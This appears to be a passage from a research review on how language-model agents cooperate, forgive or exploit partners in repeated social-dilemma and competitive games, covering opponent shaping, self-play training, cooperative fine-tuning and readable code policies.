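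Discouraging antisocial behavior is a form of norm enforcement. In the strike, everyone benefits if enough workers stop work, but each can earn a day's wages by working. An agent has to persuade others to join and give them a reason not to defect. An agent that is bad at this might be too tolerant or retaliate in a way that persuades nobody, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

Smith and colleagues note that several teams' agents scored much higher in development than in the final, possibly because the teams fitted their designs too closely to the public scenarios. The model sometimes lost track of its goal or produced irrelevant text. These results come from one small model and don't establish a limit for larger ones.

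### Training language models with other players

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make language models less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models that initially tended to cooperate in social dilemmas. The models became opportunistic and learned to exploit even advanced models. Weis and colleagues saw the same result in small networks that learned only from each other.

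Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a learning method that accounts for the co-player's learning. Across three two-player games, the resulting agents earned more together and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. The improvement came from the learning rule, so it isn't evidence that training with varied partners helps.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language model, the shaper, trains with another that is learning at the same time. The shaper updates its weights only after a series of games, during which its partner updates several times, so its experience includes real changes in the partner's policy. But those changes are responses to the shaper's own play, and the purpose is to steer the partner rather than tolerate it. The learners also see only the last round, which is too little to distinguish a one-time mistake from a lasting change in behavior.

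Other researchers vary the partner's style. *EpiAgent* (2026) trains a small model through self-play in bargaining and poker, using three personas for bargaining and four for poker to encourage varied play. It then tests the model with five opponents and averages the rewards. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains models with an evolutionary method in negotiation and bargaining games, and its test opponents include an existing Gemini model. Average results with several opponents can show that training generalizes, but not how an agent responds when one opponent changes its behavior. Researchers could easily create such a change in a language-model partner by replacing its persona instructions halfway through a game.

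Training can also change a model's tolerance without any partners. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on written reasoning from the public goods game, using only passages that considered long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, including three not in the training data. But 98% of the selected passages ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have partly learned just to cooperate more. The model also played with copies of itself, so the higher rates don't show whether it would stop cooperating with a partner that turned against it.

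None of these studies, of trained or untrained models, measured how deployed agents respond when a partner's behavior changes. Figures from laboratory games would be an unreliable substitute, because a single remark about mistakes changed GPT-4's response to a defection, and a deployed agent's prompt contains much more, such as its user's instructions and records of other tasks.

### Policies that people can read

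Researchers can look for tolerance in the code when a policy is a program, but they have to infer it from behavior when the policy is a neural network or a language model. *Code-Space Response Oracles*, the March 2026 version of PSRO in which a language model writes each new policy, gives an idea of what they can find in the code.

One of its best programs for 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors runs 32 predictors, each based on a different assumption about how the opponent plays. The program weights their votes by the fifth power of their recent scores. If one predictor's score is twice another's, its vote counts 32 times as much, so the program quickly comes to rely on whichever predictor is currently scoring best. A program for repeated poker estimates how often the opponent folds, and it bluffs more when that estimate is high.

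Such quick reactions help in a competitive game, but in the prisoner's dilemma the same weighting could make a program adopt a new model of its partner after one surprising defection. Someone reading the code would see this risk before the program played. They could also find a grim trigger, which would appear as a variable that records a defection and never resets. However, both of the paper's games are zero-sum, so its programs did not need a rule for forgiveness.

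The experiments also show that a policy's performance depends on which opponents the language model knows about when writing it. In rock-paper-scissors, policies written without information about opponents lost by an average of 614 points to the test program that beat them most heavily. The average loss fell to 67 points when the model was given descriptions of the current opponents. Showing the model the five most important opponents generally worked better than showing it every opponent in the equilibrium mixture, probably because that mixture often consisted of little more than the newest policy. In those cases, the model wrote a program that beat the newest policy but was fragile against the rest.
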